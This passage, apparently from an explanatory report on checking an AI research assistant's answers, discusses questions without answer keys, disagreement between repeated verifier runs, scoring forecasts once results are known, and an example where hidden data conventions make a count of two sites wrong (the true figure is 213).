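Some questions that users ask the research assistant, such as whether a company should enter a new market, have no answer key, and no auditor can settle them. The developer can still list what information each layer receives and count how often the layers disagree. If two runs of a check give opposite verdicts on the same draft, one of them must be wrong. In the earlier example, comparing two runs of the support check would have exposed a problem with the 58 wrong answers it accepted in only one run, but the 31 it accepted in both would have looked just like good answers.

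Sometimes the developer can wait to learn the right answer. If the assistant forecasts a company's sales, the developer can score both the forecast and the verifiers' verdicts on it once the actual figures come out. But the world may have changed by then, and a stack that works on sales forecasts may not work on questions about strategy.

In other cases somebody knows the answer, but it isn't in anything the stack can read. Venkat and Anjali give an illustrative example in which a user asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. The system counts the rows whose location column names the state and reports two. The right answer is 213, because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago and now records the state in each site's identifier. The table exists, the arithmetic is right, and five attempts might well agree. Only someone who maintains the data would know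 about the change. Venkat and Anjali propose that these people write down their definitions so that a program can test answers against them, but they haven't yet measured whether this works.
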